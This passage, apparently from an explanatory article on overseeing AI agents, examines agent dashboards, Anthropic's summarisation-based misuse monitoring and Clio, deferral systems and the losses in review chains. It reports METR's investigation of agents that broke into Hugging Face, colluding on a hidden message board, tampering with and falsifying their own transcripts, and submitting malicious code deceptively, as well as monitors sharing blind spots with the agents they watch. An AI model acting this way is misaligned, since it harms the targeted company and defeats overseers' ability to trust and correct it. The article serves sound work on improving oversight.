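The first two gains were statistically significant. The third fell just short of significance after Long and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, and the last two were well short. With 16 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in control. But when asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose the tool and three chose their usual setup.

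Software can usually detect an agent's status, such as whether it is running, waiting or finished, without understanding the task. Judging whether the work is right requires knowing what the user wanted and the details of what the agent did. A blinking card shows a developer that an agent has a question, but the developer still needs to know the code to answer it well. If an agent makes mistakes and never asks a question, its card stays blue while it runs and turns green when it finishes, just as it would if the work were right.

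In terms of situation awareness, the dashboard helped people perceive what was happening but did much less to help them understand it, and may even have weakened their understanding. Two developers said that without the tool, switching between sessions had forced them to work out again what each agent was doing, which fixed it in their memory. They did this less often with the dashboard. One developer described this as giving up an internal representation of the work, and another admitted to not thinking as hard. A third felt inclined to keep going and was less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect anything deeply. These remarks come from a few interviews, and the study didn't measure how well anyone understood the code.

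The study also didn't measure how many faults the developers caught. They did not have to review or merge code, and the researchers only lightly checked that each reported completion matched a real change. Tickets per minute, like fan-out, therefore measures how much work got done. To test whether the dashboard helps or harms oversight, researchers could plant faults in some of the agents' work and compare how many faults people catch with and without it.

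Until someone does that, a monitoring screen can at least avoid presenting a reported status as a confirmed result. The migration agent's card could read "agent reports finished" and reserve the green tick for checks made by someone or something other than the agent. The bars for the missing records would count as such a check only if the screen took its numbers from the two databases rather than from the agent's summary. Long and colleagues recommend giving developers a quick way back from the overview to the evidence they need to judge the work. For the 500 rejected records, that could be a link on the card that opens a random 20 of them beside the records they supposedly duplicate.

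## AI systems that summarise and select for human reviewers

A reviewer who opens a card on a dashboard still has to read the work behind it. An AI model can do most of that reading and give the reviewer a short report, or only the few cases that seem to need human review. This saves a lot of time, but the reviewer depends on the model to pick out what matters.

### From a long record to a short report

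In October 2024 Anthropic launched a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. Some misuse of the feature shows up only across many requests. For example, a user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores each request separately can't distinguish the two. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic dealt with this problem.

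A model first summarises each interaction (a prompt and Claude's response). An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and its summary has a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language.

The system then groups the summaries, usually by user, and a model writes a report on each group. A model can read hundreds of summaries together, but the originals are so long that it can read only one at a time. Each report describes the kinds of use and any possible harms, and cites typical interactions so that a person can look them up. The model also gives each report a harm tier, following written definitions with examples. Anthropic uses the tiers to choose what its staff will review.

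At the average reading speed Brysbaert reports, a person would need more than ten hours to read a 200,000-token interaction that was all text, and about a minute to read a 300-token summary.

Anthropic also instructed the model to flag clearly harmful use that the definitions did not cover. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which nobody had thought to include.

### How far the accuracy figures go

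Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the interaction summaries with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for a reader to decide whether the use was harmful. Both figures include summaries with minor faults, and Sumers and colleagues don't say how many summaries the staff checked.

These averages are a poor measure of how the summariser handles rare cases. Suppose one interaction in 100 contains a suspicious detail. A summariser that always leaves out that detail but summarises the other 99 interactions completely still scores 99% for completeness. The sample included some deliberate misuse by Anthropic's testers, but the results don't show how the summariser did on those cases alone.

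The reports on groups were harder to check. A staff member read the report and, if it seemed to show a violation, opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The staff found the reports highly reliable. However, this procedure tests only reports that suggest harm, so nobody opens the originals when a report wrongly makes a user look harmless.

Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour the system found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Sumers and colleagues conclude that the existing safeguards are largely effective. That may be right, but the system would also have found little if it had missed most of the misuse.

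### Patterns across many users

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes another Anthropic system, which looks for patterns across all users instead of examining them one by one. A model notes the topic of each conversation. Software converts the topics into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together when the topics are closer in meaning, and uses them to group the conversations into clusters. A model then gives each cluster a title and a summary and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. An analyst can start with a few dozen broad categories and work down to thousands of narrow ones, much as Shneiderman recommends.

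To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. A person who spent one minute on each would need nearly 1,700 hours.

Clio helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. Such coordinated misuse can be invisible in any single conversation.

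Clio is less suitable for finding a single dangerous user. To protect privacy, it discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, so the analyst never sees something that only one person does. Errors could also hide a rare topic. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time, which implies about 20 categories. If 100 of 100,000 conversations belonged in one of them, and the 6% of conversations that Clio misplaces were spread evenly, that category would contain 94 conversations that belong there and about 315 that don't. It would look about four times as large as it was, and most of what an analyst read there would be irrelevant.

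### What each level leaves out

Summarising summaries is an older idea than these systems. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes how OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, until one summary covered the book. The researchers wanted a way to train models on work that people can't easily evaluate, and their raters could judge the summaries quickly without having read the books. The model was far weaker than current ones, and about 5% of its summaries matched the quality of human-written ones.

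Errors can build up when a system summarises its own summaries over several levels. A detail reaches the reader only if every level keeps it, so if each level keeps 90% of the important details, three levels keep 0.9³, or about 73%. A model that sees only the summaries from the level below also can't correct a mistake in them, and a person who compares its summary with those summaries won't find the mistake, because they agree.

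A summariser may also drop a detail because it doesn't matter yet. In the earlier example of the leaked customer records, a summary of the first steps might say only "created test data to reproduce the bug". The model that summarises the whole run then has no way to link customer records to the folder that the agent later publishes.

### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines what the agents did and why. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had posted more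 than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, reading them all would take one person 68,000 hours, or about 34 years of full-time work.

They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed sub-agents. The agents searched for patterns and picked out a few passages for people to read. The work used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 a transcript, compared with a twentieth of a cent a conversation for Clio. The transcripts were far longer than Clio's conversations, and the questions went much deeper than naming a topic.

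The analysis agents' reports came to well over a thousand pages. Many were hard to follow and didn't highlight the most important findings. They were also hard to check because a message from the board made little sense without a lot of context. The investigators had less to read than if they had worked without the agents, but it was still too much, and METR says the investigators often had to defer to the agents.

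Some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent missed a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects other errors remain. It thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them, but nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available.

The results also depended heavily on how the investigators worded a question. When they searched for agents with a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, they found at least 20%. Earlier searches used looser criteria that also counted some other kinds of tampering, and found about 50%.

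### What METR could not check

The investigators could not query the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI also set the period they investigated, so they did not examine what the agents did after 13 July. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. About 7% contained entries that the agents had falsified, though as far as the investigators could tell, these were all small and obvious tests. The investigators also repeated some anecdotes from the analysis agents without being able to verify them in the transcripts.

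The choice of transcripts also mattered. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. Such a search tends to find agents that did what investigators already know about. OpenAI later supplied 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR says the return visits led it to expand and revise its report significantly.

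To estimate what was still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Because the sample was random, this check did not depend on an AI model to identify important messages.

### Sending each case to the right person

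A company with a steady stream of cases needs a rule for choosing which ones people review. In work on learning to defer, researchers train a system to decide whether an AI model should handle a case or pass it to a person. The simplest way to allow for people's limited time is to cap the share of cases the system may pass to them, as in *Who Should Predict?* (2023).

A single cap ignores differences between reviewers. In this invented example, two reviewers each have time to check one change, and the table gives each reviewer's chance of judging each change correctly.

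| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Change to payment code | 95% | 90% |
| Change to database code | 90% | 60% |

If the payment change arrives first and goes to A, who is better at it, B has to take the database change. The expected number of correct judgements is then 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. Sending the payment change to B and the database change to A gives 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80. The system has to consider both changes together to find the better arrangement.

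*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a system that assigns fraud cases to reviewers in larger teams. One model estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each reviewer is to judge it correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, such as a day's work, within each reviewer's workload limit. Setting limits by batch matters because a workload that is manageable on average over a month can still be impossible on a given day.

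In tests on artificial bank account applications, based on real ones, with nine simulated fraud analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. A missed fraud cost between 3.5 and 88 times as much as a wrongly rejected application, depending on the scenario.

The gain is modest and comes from simulated analysts, who work equally well on every case until they reach their limit.

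### Reviewers who tire

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that considers how many cases a person has already handled when deciding who gets the next one. The simulated person's performance improves during a short warm-up and then declines.

In one example curve for a session of 100 cases, the person starts at 90% accuracy and peaks at 100% after five cases. If they handle every case, their accuracy falls to about 85% after 38 cases and 73% after 60. An AI classifier that is right 75% of the time would be more accurate than the person after about 54 cases. After the peak, each case passed to the person slightly lowers their accuracy on all later ones, so FALCON learns to save them for the cases where they are most useful.

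The tests used four sets of images, including colon tissue slides and photographs sorted by emotion. FALCON was more accurate than the competing methods at every level of human involvement. It also did best when the simulated person stayed above 80% accuracy.

Turan's model of a tiring reviewer made a similar assumption about fatigue, and neither model used data from real reviewers. FALCON had an advantage because the competing methods assumed constant human accuracy, while accuracy in the simulation usually fell. The simulated people did not recover during a session. Their accuracy depended only on how many cases they had handled, so they were as likely to misjudge an easy image as a hard one. Real reviewers probably tire faster on difficult cases, which a deferral system tends to send them.

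Using either system to oversee agents would require past cases with known correct answers. Alves and colleagues trained DeCCaF on about 2,900 decisions from each analyst. At ten minutes a review, each analyst would need about 480 hours to make that many decisions. Someone would also have to establish which decisions were right, and nobody may know that when the faults in an agent's work are silent.

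### Losses along a review chain

These systems can form a chain, in which a monitor selects cases, a model summarises them and a person reads the summaries. Suppose separate tests show that the monitor flags 90% of faults, the summariser keeps the evidence of 90%, and the reviewer catches 80%. If the stages fail independently, together they find:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648

| Stage | Faults that reach it, out of 1,000 | Faults lost |
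|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 1,000 | 100 |
| Summary | 900 | 90 |
| Reviewer | 810 | 162 |
| Found at the end | 648 | |

The chain misses 35% of faults, although no stage misses more than 20%. Even a perfect reviewer would find only 81%, because the other 19% never appear in what they read.

The chain may still be the best option. Without summaries, a reviewer who could read only a fifth of the flagged records in full would find 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 14% of the faults, assuming they still caught 80% of those in the records they read.

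The stages probably don't fail independently. If each stage lost different faults, the losses would add up to 40% and the chain would find 60%. If the reviewer would have missed every fault that the monitor and the summariser lose, the chain would find 80%. Overlap between misses therefore raises the share of faults that the chain finds, whereas it makes a second reader less useful. But it also means that the chain misses the same kinds of fault every time. A chain that finds 80% of faults but never finds a leaked password may be worse than one that finds 65% of every kind.

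A company can avoid assuming independence by planting known faults at the start of the chain and counting how many the reviewer reports at the end.

### Shared blind spots

Planted faults may be easier for a monitor to find than an agent's real ones. When the monitor and the agent use the same model, or models with similar training, whatever caused the agent's mistake may also stop the monitor from recognising it. For example, if the agent wrongly treats a public folder as private, the monitor may too. If the monitor caught 60% of the agent's real faults instead of 90%, the chain above would find only 43% of them.

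METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading in the Hugging Face investigation, often accepted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The same model was behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Another analysis agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first account might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

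The investigators saw no evidence that the analysis agents lied, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They also can't tell from this case whether the shared model caused the charitable judgments, because a model from another company might have been just as charitable. Researchers could test this by having several models and some people judge the same transcripts. Anthropic's command classifier avoids this kind of influence by not reading the agent's explanations, but METR needed the agents' reasoning to investigate why they acted as they did.

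Summaries also affect which questions people ask. A reviewer who reads "updated the login settings, all tests passed" may ask which tests the agent ran, but has no reason to ask where it got the new password, which the summary doesn't mention. Having several people read the same summary doesn't help, because none of them sees what it left out.

### Checking the originals

One safeguard is to link each statement in a summary to the original record, as the citations in Anthropic's reports do. A reviewer can then check a doubtful statement without searching the whole record. But the links lead only to material that the summary mentions, so a reviewer looking for omissions has to read parts of the original that the summary doesn't cite. Reviewers may also skip the links, as some participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues skipped the screenshots.

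As another safeguard, people can check a random sample of the outputs the monitor did not flag. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are faulty, and the monitor flags 90 of the 100 faulty outputs and 2% of the sound ones. It flags 288 outputs, and 10 faults remain among the other 9,712. At ten minutes each, reviewing the flagged outputs takes 48 hours. A random sample of 300 unflagged outputs takes another 50 hours to check and has only a 27% chance of including any of the remaining faults.

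Checking a random sample of unflagged outputs is a poor way to find individual faults, but it can reveal a bad monitor. If the monitor caught only 40 of the 100 faults, a random sample of 300 unflagged outputs would have an 85% chance of including at least one of the 60 it missed. A sample with no faults is less informative because, by the rule of three, it would still be compatible with a fault rate of 1%, or about 97 missed faults. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fault in the sample.

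Sumers and colleagues say that having people review unflagged traffic is impractical at the scale of modern AI services and may intrude on users' privacy. Privacy is less of an obstacle when a company checks its own agents' work, but time is still a problem because the sample in this example doubles the amount of reviewing. The company could take a large sample when it introduces a monitor and whenever it changes the monitor or the agents, and smaller samples in between.
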